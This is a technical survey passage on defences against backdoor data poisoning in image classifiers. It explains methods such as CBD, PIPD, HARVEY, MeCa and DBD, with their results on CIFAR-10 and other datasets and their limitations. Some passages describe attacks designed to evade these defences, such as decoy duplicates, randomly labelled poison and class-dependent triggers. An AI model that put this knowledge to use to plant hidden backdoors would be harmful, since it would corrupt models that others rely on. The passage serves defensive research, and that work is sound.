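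CBD also discourages the second network from using the same features as the first by reducing the mutual information between the two sets of features, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. A third, much smaller network, the discriminator, receives pairs of feature vectors, one from each main network. In some pairs both vectors come from the same image, and in others they come from different images. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, while the second network learns to make them indistinguishable. If the second network succeeds completely, its features contain no information about the first network's features, including whether the first network responded to a trigger. A small penalty on the size of the features discourages the second network from encoding unnecessary detail.

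Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pushing the second network away from the first can also remove useful information, because even after five epochs the first network has learned something about real airplanes and horses. In their tests the loss was small. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, CBD had an average ASR of 1.6% and clean accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 10.3% and 84.6% for ABL. On clean data, its accuracy was 89.0%, nearly the same as with ordinary training. CBD took 11% to 17% longer than ordinary training, because it adds only the discriminator and a few epochs of training for the first network.

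The weak point is deciding when to stop training the first network. If training stops too early, the network may not have learned the trigger, and if it stops too late, the network will have learned too much about the clean images. WaNet had the highest ASR of the six attacks, at 4.2%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first network has trouble learning its subtle warp. They choose between three, five and eight epochs based on accuracy on held-out training data, which does not reveal a backdoor.

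Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat CBD by making the poison harder to learn. They trained a network for the purpose and added faint noise to each poisoned image to keep the image's loss on that network high. The BadNets attack with this noise failed, with an ASR of 4.3% against CBD, probably because the noise was fitted to the attacker's network and did not work on a new one with different starting weights. The random labels described above, however, do not depend on any particular network and do slow the backdoor down.

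### Isolating the poison in several rounds

ABL can miss most of the poisoned images and still work because it unlearns the backdoor rule. Finding nearly all of them takes a better filter than loss, which is crude because some classes are easier to learn than others. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) uses loss only as a starting point. Its method, PIPD, trains a network for 200 epochs with ABL's modified loss, then takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a suspect set and the 20% with the highest loss as a presumed clean set.

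The next step is to look inside the network for signs of the trigger. Each convolutional layer contains many channels, and each channel responds to a different pattern. For every channel, PIPD calculates

d = (highest response in the suspect set) − (μ + 3σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses in the presumed clean set. If a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on clean images, and its highest response to a suspect image is 3.1, then d is 2.1. A large d means that the channel responds to something in the suspect set that is almost absent from the clean one.

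PIPD selects the channels with the largest d in each layer and, for each image in the dataset, adds up their responses. It then clusters the images by this total into a low group and a high group, and treats the high group as suspected poison. It adds the low group to the presumed clean set, which gives better estimates of μ and σ, and repeats the process for eight rounds. PIPD does not train the network any further during these rounds.

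PIPD works much better with several rounds than with one. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the first round wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean images on average, and this share fell steadily in later rounds. When PIPD stopped after one round, BadNets and Blend still succeeded almost every time. After three rounds, the ASR was below 2% for all four attacks tested.

PIPD uses the highest response in the suspect set instead of the average, so it can tolerate clean images wrongly included in that set. Even when 80% of the suspect set was clean, the method caught at least 99.7% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean images. Its recall on seven attacks averaged 99.95%, with a false positive rate of 0.06%, which would mean losing about 29 images from a dataset with 47,500 clean ones. ABL's filter had a recall of 90.6% and a false positive rate of 1.07%, which would mean losing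 about 508 clean images from the same dataset.

PIPD finishes with 20 epochs of unlearning, which raises the loss on a suspected image only while the network still gives that image the attacker's label. ABL, by contrast, raises the loss without limit, and Chen and colleagues found that this damages clean accuracy. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD had an average ASR of 0.43% and an average clean accuracy of 94.5%, which was slightly higher than the average clean accuracy without a defence.

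The total of 220 epochs is not much more than the 200 that the undefended models received. A more serious limitation is that PIPD assumes the defender knows the dataset is poisoned. Its clustering algorithm always produces two groups, so it would flag some images in a clean dataset too. The tests also covered no poisoning rates below 5%. At a rate of 0.3%, only 150 images would be poisoned, so at least 70% of the 500 suspects would be clean. PIPD tolerated a higher proportion of clean images in the test with a contaminated suspect set, but the researchers made sure that the rest of that set was poisoned.

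### Keeping the images that are hard to learn

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, published in July 2026, selects a coreset, a small part of a dataset that trains a model about as well as the whole. Methods for choosing a coreset often discard images that a network learns easily, because they contribute little to training. Zhao and Wressnegger's method does not try to identify the poisoned images, but if the early-learning assumption holds, they will be among those discarded.

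The method measures difficulty by the entropy of the network's prediction,

H = −(sum of p · ln p over all classes)

where p is the probability the network gives to each class. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the network has no idea and 0.69 if it is evenly torn between two classes. If it is 99% sure of one class and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.08.

A single measurement is unreliable because an image's entropy varies from epoch to epoch, and by the end of training most clean images have low entropy too. The method therefore measures entropy after each of 40 epochs, rescales the values each time so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, and averages the rescaled values for each image. An image that the network learned in the second epoch will have a low average even if the entropy of thousands of others falls later.

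A ten-epoch warm-up precedes these 40 epochs. It gives the network time to learn the trigger and also determines how many images to keep, so the trainer does not have to guess a percentage. The cut-off is the average entropy of the images that the network classifies correctly, which produced a coreset of about 55% of CIFAR-10, 33% of the traffic signs and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet.

Defending against slow-learning attacks such as WaNet takes one more step. In each of the 40 epochs, after training on the whole dataset, the method trains again on the images with above-average entropy, using vaguer labels. The target for a horse becomes 19% "horse" and 9% for each of the other nine classes. This makes the network even less certain about images that were already difficult, most of which are clean, and so widens the entropy gap between them and the poisoned images. Unlike ABL, which applies unlearning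 to the images it suspects, this method applies it to the images it is likely to keep. The trainer then discards this network and trains a new one on the coreset.

The method would make a poor poison filter, because in the BadNets test it dropped about 43% of the clean images along with all the poisoned ones. Yet clean accuracy averaged 94.4% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the same as without a defence, and ASR averaged 1.8%. The highest ASR was 5.7%, for Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade defences that separate poison from clean data. About 150 of its poisoned images got into the coreset. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.8%, slightly better than ordinary training, so the method does little harm when the data isn't poisoned.

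Training on fewer images also saves time, which made up for the time spent selecting them on two of the three datasets. The whole procedure took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times as long on the traffic signs and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

These savings depend on the dataset having surplus easy images. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the method against an attacker who removes the easier half of CIFAR-10 before poisoning and releasing it. The method then kept about 76% of the remaining images, and accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Randomly labeling half the poisoned images did more damage. The input-aware attack then succeeded 71% of the time on an undefended model and still succeeded 30% of the time on one trained with the coreset.

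## Does strengthening the backdoor help to find the poisons?

Strengthening the backdoor helps to find the poisons, at least at poisoning rates of 5% and above. ABL and CBD use networks that have learned the trigger early but have also begun to learn the real classes. HARVEY and MeCa go further by training a network to respond to the trigger and misclassify as much else as possible, then using it as a detector. The network's prediction matches the label "airplane" on a horse with a patch, but not the label "horse" on an ordinary horse. An ordinary backdoored network is a poor detector once training has finished, because by then its predictions match nearly all the labels, clean and poisoned.

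Zhao and Wressnegger, who introduced HARVEY, argue that a backdoored detector is also easier to train than a clean one, because it only has to learn the trigger. A clean detector has to learn to recognise classes such as airplanes and horses without picking up the trigger, which is the same problem the detector is meant to help solve.

Earlier versions of the idea needed clean data. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues mixed the suspect dataset with a small set of randomly labelled clean images. These images counted heavily in the loss, so the network could no longer connect the shape of a horse with the label "horse". It still connected the patch with "airplane", because none of the clean images contained the trigger. This method, called confusion training, needs about 250 to 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. *BaDExpert*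 (2023) instead applies mislabelled clean images to a finished model, and *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) unlearns a few clean examples. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) relies on a network simple enough to do badly on the real classes but complex enough to learn the trigger.

HARVEY and MeCa select images from the poisoned dataset to unlearn, so they don't need a clean reference set. They can tolerate some mistakes at first because each round of training should make the next selection more accurate.

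### Turning the loss around

HARVEY needs a rule for deciding when the detector agrees with a label. It uses reverse cross-entropy, which comes from research on mislabelled data.

Ordinary cross-entropy compares the network's prediction p with a distribution q that gives the label y a probability of 1 and every other class 0:

CE = −(sum of q(k) · ln p(k) over all classes k) = −ln p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y for the image x. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions:

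RCE = −(sum of p(k) · ln q(k) over all classes k)

The term for the label disappears, because ln 1 is 0. For the other classes q is 0, which has no logarithm, so the method replaces 0 with a tiny number ε and writes C for −ln ε. Each of the other classes then contributes C times its predicted probability. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p(y|x), so

RCE = C · (1 − p(y|x))

This loss ranges from 0, when the network gives the label a probability of 1, to C, when it gives the label a probability of 0. HARVEY sets its threshold at the midpoint, C/2, and treats images with a lower loss as poisoned. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it has no obvious midpoint to use.

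At C/2, p(y|x) is exactly one half, whatever the value of ε. The rule therefore flags an image if the detector gives its label a probability above 50%. (This is just as well, because the paper states an ε of 10⁻⁵ but a threshold of 4.6052, which belongs to 10⁻⁴.)

Reverse cross-entropy and ordinary cross-entropy both fall as p(y|x) rises, so they rank the images in the same order. Zhao and Wressnegger say reverse cross-entropy separates the two groups better, but an ordinary cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 (ln 2) would flag exactly the same images as a reverse cross-entropy threshold of C/2. Their comparison instead used an ordinary cross-entropy threshold of 5.0, which flags every image whose label gets a probability above 0.7%. That removed too many clean images, and average accuracy over four attacks fell from 93.3% to 87.5%. Reverse cross-entropy is still useful because it comes with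 a sensible threshold, which matters to a defender who cannot tune one.

### HARVEY's four stages

On CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Put the 25,000 images with the lowest reverse cross-entropy in a suspect set and the other 25,000 in a presumed clean set, then discard the network.
2. Train a new network, the reference model, for 20 rounds. Each round has ten epochs of learning on suspect images and one epoch of unlearning on the presumed clean set. Then split the whole dataset again at C/2, and use the half of the new suspect set with the lowest loss for the next round's learning.
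3. Split the final suspect set a second time, using the reference model as it was after the first round. Move the images with a high loss back to the clean set.
4. Train the final model on the clean set for 100 epochs in the ordinary way.

Several details of stage 2 keep the training stable. The learning step uses ABL's modified loss, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.5, so that the network does not fit the remaining clean images too closely. The unlearning loss has a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary loss and applies only to images the network still classifies correctly. The method also adds images if needed so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original number, or 50 images per class in CIFAR-10.

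Stage 2 depends on a feedback loop. Suppose the poisoning rate is 10% and all 5,000 poisoned images are in the first suspect set. That set then has a poisoning rate of 20%, so a network trained on it learns a stronger backdoor and fewer real features. Unlearning the other 25,000 images removes more of the real features. In a test with the Blend attack, the split stabilized after about ten rounds.

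### Why one split is not enough

The last reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it classifies almost every image as an airplane. It therefore also gives most clean airplanes a low loss, and the split at C/2 leaves them in the suspect set along with the poisoned horses.

Throwing out the whole suspect set would remove the backdoor, but the final model would have few airplane images to learn from. If it never recognised an airplane, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 90%.

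The reference model from the first round has a weaker backdoor and has still learned something about the real classes. Its loss is high on many clean airplanes and low on the poisoned images, so it can separate the two. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried later versions of the reference model for this second split. With the version from round nine, clean accuracy fell because the loss on clean airplanes was also low. The two splits need detectors of different strengths, so HARVEY takes both from one training run.

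### How well HARVEY works

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks: BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack, WaNet, the label-consistent attack (CLB), and Trojan, whose patch the attacker optimises to excite particular neurons. The poisoning rate was 10% for all but CLB, which poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10. The main tests used ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-34 and the small WRN-16-1. The table gives percentages averaged over the six attacks.

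| Dataset and network | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, HARVEY | ASR, HARVEY | ASR, ABL | ASR, CBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73 | 93.56 | 0.85 | 11.23 | 16.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 89.64 | 88.91 | 1.19 | 5.54 | 15.04 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 97.25 | 96.57 | 0.00 | 34.83 | 31.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.02 | 57.08 | 0.11 | 16.95 | 3.29 |

An ASR of 0.85% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce in a model with 94% accuracy. (The six individual results for ResNet-18 average about 0.76%, with an accuracy of 93.5%.) HARVEY was also consistent. Its highest ASR in any of these tests was 1.83%, whereas WaNet succeeded 56% of the time against ABL and the input-aware attack 69% of the time against CBD. The comparison was fair to ABL, since the researchers tried several thresholds for it and reported the best result.

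HARVEY catches nearly all the poisoned images but also flags many clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its recall averaged 99.7%, but about a third of the images it flagged were clean. In the BadNets test it removed all 5,000 poisoned images and roughly 4,000 clean ones, a false positive rate of about 9%. Accuracy hardly fell, probably because CIFAR-10 has more easy images than training needs, as the coreset results also showed.

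HARVEY also reduced accuracy only slightly when the dataset was clean. With a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 93.87% to 93.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 97.4% on the traffic signs. With a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, it fell from 58.4% to 57.8%.

HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, nearly half of it in stage 2. Ordinary training took 0.52 hours, ABL 0.56 and CBD 0.60. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and Wressnegger describe HARVEY as slightly faster than ABL and CBD, but their timings show that it is slower, as they correctly wrote in the 2025 conference version.

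Unlearning was essential. Without it, average accuracy over four attacks dropped to 84.2% and the average ASR rose from 0.8% to 4.9%. The last stage was also tested with semi-supervised learning, which uses the flagged images without their labels. This lowered the ASR of all four attacks to below 0.5% but took six times as long as ordinary training.

HARVEY is sensitive to two settings. The threshold in the learning step is 0.01, and raising it to 0.02 made HARVEY misplace poisoned images from the input-aware attack and WaNet. The weight on unlearning is also 0.01, and at 0.015 or more, either accuracy fell or the split stopped working.

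### A decoy for HARVEY

The appendix to the 2026 version describes an attack designed to mislead HARVEY. The attacker replaces some clean images with many copies of a single airplane picture. A network learns these copies very quickly, and the attacker hopes HARVEY will isolate them instead of the poisoned images.

Zhao and Wressnegger combined this trick with each of their six attacks, once with "airplane" as the target class and once with "automobile". The highest ASR was 2.6%, for WaNet. Clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced varied images.

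This is a fairly weak test. The decoy gives the network something else that is easy to learn, but the trigger remains just as easy to learn as before, and HARVEY's suspect set can hold both. A trainer could also find exact copies with a simple search. An attack that made the trigger slower to learn, for example by giving some poisoned images random labels, would be a stronger test of the assumption behind HARVEY's first split.

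### MeCa tests how stable a prediction is

MeCa, by Pu and colleagues, instead looks for images whose predictions change easily, because these are more likely to be clean.

MeCa covers part of each image with a patch of its own, using the same masking formula as an attacker who adds a trigger. The position of the patch is random, and its content comes from the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change the pixels to make the network do worse. MeCa then compares the prediction p for the original image with the prediction p̂ for the altered one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

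KL = sum of p(k) · ln(p(k) / p̂(k)) over all classes k

The divergence is zero if the prediction does not change. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.9 to 0.5 in a clean picture and, for simplicity, that one other class has the remaining probability. The divergence is then 0.37. If the probability of "airplane" in a poisoned picture falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, the divergence is 0.009. The patch may hide the horse's head in the poisoned picture, but a visible trigger is enough for the network to predict "airplane".

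In trials on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, most images poisoned by BadNets or Blend had stable predictions, but so did some clean images. MeCa therefore uses this score only to choose clean images to unlearn, not to identify poisoned images directly.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the network trains on the images not yet presumed clean, which at the start is the whole dataset. MeCa then scores every image, moves those with the least stable predictions into a presumed clean set, and makes the network unlearn them. The presumed clean set grows each epoch, so the poisoning rate among the remaining images rises. In a trial on CIFAR-10, the network's attack success rate (ASR) rose and its clean accuracy fell, as intended.

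At the end, MeCa treats an image as poisoned if this network classifies it correctly and as clean otherwise. This is nearly the same rule as HARVEY's, because an image whose label has a probability above 50% is always classified correctly. With ten classes, though, a label can have the highest probability even below 50%, so MeCa would flag slightly more images than HARVEY if both used the same detector.

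MeCa trains a new model on the presumed clean images. It then uses this model to relabel every flagged image, rather than using a second split to recover clean members of the target class, and fine-tunes the model on the complete dataset. A horse with a patch and the label "airplane" should be relabeled "horse", and fine-tuning on that image also teaches the model to ignore the patch. However, a model that has seen too few clean airplanes may mislabel the clean airplanes that were flagged.

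### MeCa's results

Pu and colleagues tested MeCa on four datasets with a ResNet-18 and a stated poisoning rate of 5%. The standard attacks were BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet and PhysicalBA, which uses a Firefox logo as its trigger. They also tried three attacks that others had designed to evade detection (TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch), all of which add cover samples. The table gives averages in per cent before relabelling. The accuracy figures come from the tests of the standard attacks.

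| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, MeCa | ASR of standard attacks, before and after | ASR of evasive attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 94.14 | 70.20 | 84.28 → 0.00 | 62.83 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12 | 85.14 | 88.36 → 0.53 | 51.27 → 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.62 | 58.99 | 88.36 → 0.22 | 55.47 → 0.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.79 | 37.86 | 98.80 → 0.00 | 37.13 → 0.00 |

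The loss of 24 percentage points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, would make the method hard to use there. Pu and colleagues attribute the loss to the dataset's small size. It has only 9,469 training images, so losing many of them lowers accuracy. All seven defences they compared with MeCa had even lower accuracy, the best reaching 68%.

MeCa's ASR of zero is not clearly better than HARVEY's 0.85%. In the same paper, an undefended model trained on clean CIFAR-10 also had an ASR of 0.00%, with an accuracy of 87.9%. If that model's mistakes were spread evenly, about 1.3% of triggered images should have ended up in the target class by accident.

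The results against evasive attacks are also less impressive than they look, because several of the attacks were weak even without a defence. TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class, succeeded 63% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 models but only 14% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. Pu and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack works less than 20% of the time, so by their standard TaCT had already failed on Tiny-ImageNet before MeCa was applied. Adaptive-Patch provides stronger evidence, because it succeeded more than 90% of the time on undefended Imagenette and CIFAR-100 models and never after MeCa.

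TaCT makes the backdoor depend on the real task, because the network has to recognise the chosen class as well as the trigger. An attacker could extend this by having the trigger turn each class into a different wrong one, so that a network which had forgotten the real classes could not produce the intended wrong label. HARVEY and MeCa are both meant to remove knowledge of the real classes while keeping the backdoor, but their main tests use a single target class, which makes the backdoor easy to separate from that knowledge.

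On CIFAR-10, relabelling raised average accuracy over all eight attacks from 84.3% to 86.7% and lowered average ASR from 0.33% to 0.03%. The drop in ASR against SIG, from 2.6% to 0.2%, is surprising because SIG is a clean-label attack, so correct relabelling returns the striped images to the training set with their labels unchanged. Pu and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned the real classes is hard to backdoor by fine-tuning.

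### Does the theorem support MeCa?

Pu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why predictions for poisoned images are stable. It replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts by a weighted vote of the training images. An image x has a weight at the input z of

Q(x, z) = exp(−2γ · ‖x − z‖²)

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The predicted probability of the target class is the total weight of the images with that label divided by the total weight of all images. Take a horse with a patch and change some pixels outside the patch. Even if the clean airplanes contribute nothing, "airplane" still gets at least half the vote whenever

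total weight of poisoned images ≥ total weight of clean images

A poisoned image has the same patch as the input, so it is closer to the input than it would be without the patch. So if there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, the poisoned images have the larger total weight. By the theorem, the prediction for a perturbed poisoned image remains the target class as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones.

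That means a poisoning rate of 50%, and the tests used 5%. With 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones, a poisoned image would need on average 19 times the weight of a clean one to reach 50%. At a rate of 0.3% it would need 332 times the weight. A conspicuous trigger might still produce such a ratio, because the weights are exponential. If a poisoned image and its clean original differ only inside the trigger area, the ratio of their weights is exp(2γ·d²), where d is the size of that difference. So d² must be about twice as large at 0.3% as at 5%. A faint trigger may not produce the required ratio at either rate.

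The theorem also sets no limit on the perturbation, even though one that erased the patch would restore the original horse. It covers only poisoned images, but a detector needs predictions for poisoned images to be more stable than those for clean images. The theorem doesn't rule out that both are equally stable.

MeCa raises the poisoning rate among its suspects as it runs, so the theorem may describe its later rounds reasonably well. But the theorem cannot justify the first round, where MeCa has to choose clean images using a network trained on the original dataset. The support for that step comes from the trials with BadNets and Blend.

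### What if only a few images are poisoned?

Qi and colleagues criticise detectors that rely on differences between clean and poisoned images that arise on their own, because these differences can be weak at low poisoning rates. Their confusion training instead uses clean data to create the difference. HARVEY and MeCa also amplify a difference, but they first have to find it, HARVEY in the loss and MeCa in the stability of predictions.

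HARVEY's first split works only if the poisoned images already have a low loss. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned images. If most of them were in the high-loss half, the next step would unlearn the backdoor and strengthen whatever clean feature was easiest to learn, and the feedback loop would reinforce this mistake. Even with a perfect first split, only 0.6% of the suspects would be poisoned. The rule that keeps 50 images per class also limits this share in later rounds, since the nine classes without poisoned images contribute at least 450 clean images to each round. The poisoned images could therefore never make up more than a quarter of the data used to teach the backdoor.

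Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy at poisoning rates below 10%. At 20%, the attack success rate stayed below 2%, but accuracy dropped to between 89.6% and 92.1%.

The CLB test on Tiny-ImageNet poisoned all 500 images of the target class, which make up only 0.5% of the dataset. HARVEY caught 99% of them, so a low poisoning rate does not by itself make it fail. The ASR of 0.00% is weaker evidence, because a model with only five training images of the target class left would hardly ever predict that class, with or without a trigger. The test was also unusually favourable, because the trigger appeared on every image with the target label, so HARVEY had no clean images of that class to confuse with the poison.

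MeCa's first step is less demanding, because it only requires the least stable images to be mostly clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, even a random choice of 2,500 images would contain only seven or eight poisoned ones. The last step is harder, because the network must still retain a rule it learned from 150 images after unlearning a large part of the dataset. Pu and colleagues tested MeCa on clean CIFAR-10 data and at poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, but not at any rate between 0 and 5%.

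Some of their other tests may have used lower poisoning rates than they state. They list a rate of 5% for SIG on every dataset, but a clean-label attack can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet, because no class is larger than that. If SIG didn't change the labels in those tests, MeCa reduced its ASR from 95% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100 at a rate of 1% or less, and from 99% to zero on Tiny-ImageNet at a rate of 0.5% or less.

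## Does learning features without labels keep the backdoor out?

A dirty-label attack needs both an altered image and a false label. For example, an attacker might add a small square to the corner of a horse picture and label it "airplane." Without the label, nothing connects the square with airplanes, so a network that learns its features from images alone should represent the picture much like other horse pictures.

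In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with and without labels, then drew two-dimensional maps of the features. The poisoned BadNets images formed their own cluster when training used labels, but stayed close to images of their true classes when it didn't. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) builds on this result. It works well against dirty-label attacks, but the argument does not cover clean-label attacks, and networks can learn features of some triggers even without labels.

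### Features from unlabelled images

DBD's first stage is self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. It uses SimCLR, a contrastive method, meaning that the network learns by comparing images. SimCLR takes a batch of 512 images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. For each of the 1,024 copies, the network has to pick out the other copy of the same image from the remaining 1,023. The loss for copy i with partner j is

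−ln [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over all k ≠ i ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. This is cross-entropy with 1,023 possible answers, so a blind guess has a loss of 6.93. Two crops of one photograph may show different parts of a horse, and a network that recognises the shapes and textures of horses will match them more easily.

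The alterations also damage many triggers. A crop can cut off a patch in the corner, and a change of colour can hide a faint overlay. Huang and colleagues train for only 100 epochs, a tenth of the number they used for their feature maps, because keeping the trigger out of the features matters more to them than making the features very good. The choice of self-supervised method matters little, since the ASR was at most 1.3% for each of four attacks with either of two other methods.

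### Bringing the labels back

In the second stage, the trainer freezes these features and trains only the final layer, for ten epochs, on all 50,000 images with their labels. The poisoned horse now has the features of a horse and the label "airplane", like an ordinary labelling mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore use symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), a loss designed for mislabelled data:

SCE = 0.1 · CE + RCE

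CE is ordinary cross-entropy and RCE is the reverse cross-entropy that HARVEY also uses, C · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the label. The benefit shows in how hard each image pulls on the network's raw score for its label. Under ordinary cross-entropy the pull is 1 − p, so the least plausible labels pull hardest. Under SCE it is

(1 − p) · (0.1 + C·p)

If C is 9.2, a label that the model gives a 1% probability has about a twelfth as much influence on training as one it gives 50%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the 1% label would have twice as much influence as the other. The final layer can therefore learn with little influence from the false labels.

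DBD then keeps the labels of the 25,000 images with the lowest loss. A low loss here is a sign that the label is right, because the frozen features should not respond to the trigger, whereas ABL treats a low loss as a sign of poison. In the original tests at a poisoning rate of 5%, the half that DBD kept contained 8 poisoned images for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38 for WaNet, compared with about 1,250 expected in a random half.

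The last stage fine-tunes the whole network for 190 epochs with semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. The other 25,000 images stay in the training set without their labels. DBD uses a method called MixMatch, in which the network guesses a label for each unlabelled image and then trains on blends of images and their labels. It minimises

average cross-entropy on labelled images + 15 · average squared error on unlabelled images

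The patched horse is also used in this training, but the network will probably guess that it is a horse. After each epoch, DBD chooses the labelled half again.

### How well DBD works

The table gives the original results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5% for the first three attacks and 2.5% for the label-consistent attack (CLB), which was tested with weaker and stronger distortion of the airplane images.

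| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DBD | ASR, no defence | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.92 | 92.41 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Blend | 94.14 | 92.18 | 98.25 | 1.73 |
| WaNet | 94.29 | 91.20 | 98.64 | 0.39 |
| CLB, weaker distortion | 94.90 | 89.67 | 99.33 | 0.01 |
| CLB, stronger distortion | 94.82 | 91.45 | 99.19 | 0.34 |

In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points against dirty-label attacks, although they describe the loss as less than 2 points. On 30 classes of ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed and the ASR was at most 0.33%.

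The researchers also tested DBD with parts removed. When they learned the features with labels and left the other stages unchanged, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the self-supervised features are essential. When they froze the self-supervised features and trained only the final layer with SCE, the attacks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time and accuracy was only about 82%. Evenly spread mistakes at that accuracy would produce a success rate of 2%, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained. The semi-supervised stage removed most of it and brought accuracy back above 91%.

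DBD does not need any network to learn the trigger, so it should be less sensitive to low poisoning rates than ABL or HARVEY. The evidence is limited but encouraging. When CLB poisoned 0.6% of the data (300 images), the ASR was below 0.5% at both distortion levels. DBD also kept the backdoor out when BadNets and other attacks poisoned up to 20% of the data.

An attack that changes only labels tests the idea even more directly. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes one that succeeded 97% of the time on undefended CIFAR-100 models. ABL did not reduce the ASR, but DBD reduced it substantially, probably because its first stage never uses the false labels. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

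The main drawback is the extra computation. Huang and colleagues report that self-supervised learning takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, the second stage 60% as much and semi-supervised learning twice as much. The whole procedure takes about 3.9 times as much computation as 200 epochs of ordinary training if these figures are per epoch, or 6.6 times as much if they are for entire stages.

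### Choosing the labels with a poisoned network

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the semi-supervised stage but replaces the self-supervised one with a poisoned network, the Victim. The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, then only on images for which its predictions have low entropy. If the early-learning assumption holds, poisoned images make up a growing share of these, and the Victim becomes better at detecting the trigger.

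The method rescales the entropies to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off for suspicion falls from 1 to 0.2 over the first three epochs and then stays there. A second network, the Beneficiary, trains for 100 epochs on the images above the cut-off, with their labels. Every five epochs, the Victim trains further and reselects these images.

With this filter alone, Blend still succeeded 77% of the time, WaNet 91% and the input-aware attack 93%. Zhu and colleagues therefore added AttentionMix, which finds the part of an image that most strongly activates the network's last feature maps and mixes it with the same part of another image. It also mixes the labels, in proportion to how important each part is to its image. The most active part of a poisoned image probably contains the trigger, so mixing damages it. AttentionMix lowered the three success rates to 1.4%, 25% and 50%.

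For another 100 epochs, the Beneficiary also trains on the suspect images, using its own predictions as labels. The ASR fell to 1.2% for WaNet and 29% for the input-aware attack, but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% for BadNets and from 2.1% to 3.3% for CLB. A network that has learned even part of the backdoor may label a patched horse "airplane", and training on that label strengthens the backdoor again.

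The method reduces this risk by subtracting the Victim's predicted probabilities from the Beneficiary's predicted label and setting negative values to zero. If the Beneficiary labels a patched horse "airplane" and the Victim gives "airplane" a probability of 0.97, the training target for "airplane" is only 0.03. If the Beneficiary labels a clean horse "horse" and the Victim gives that class a probability of 0.1, the target for "horse" is 0.9. The final version applies the same correction to the images it treats as trustworthy.

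Zhu and colleagues tested the complete method on seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR ranged from 0.17% to 1.13%, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than without a defence. They had chosen the cut-off from experiments with BadNets and Blend, but a version that sets it automatically, by fitting two bell curves to the entropies, also kept the ASR at or below 2.5%. The stated poisoning rates ranged from 10% to 50%, so the tests do not show whether the Victim could find 150 poisoned images among 50,000.

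In August 2026 Zhu and colleagues published a successor, Trapping and Removing, that combines the two roles in one network. It adds a shallow branch alongside the main network, running from the image straight to the classifier. In early training, this branch learned more of the backdoor and less about the real classes than the main network did. Extra loss terms then push the features and predictions of the shallow branch and the main network apart, and the trainer deletes the shallow branch at the end. The shallow branch may be slow to learn a complicated trigger, and the main network may learn it instead. To prevent this, the method also pushes the shallow branch to continue in the direction it took in the previous epoch, and pushes the main network away from what the shallow branch had learned by then. In tests with ten attacks, it outperformed ten other defences.

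### Judging each image in two ways

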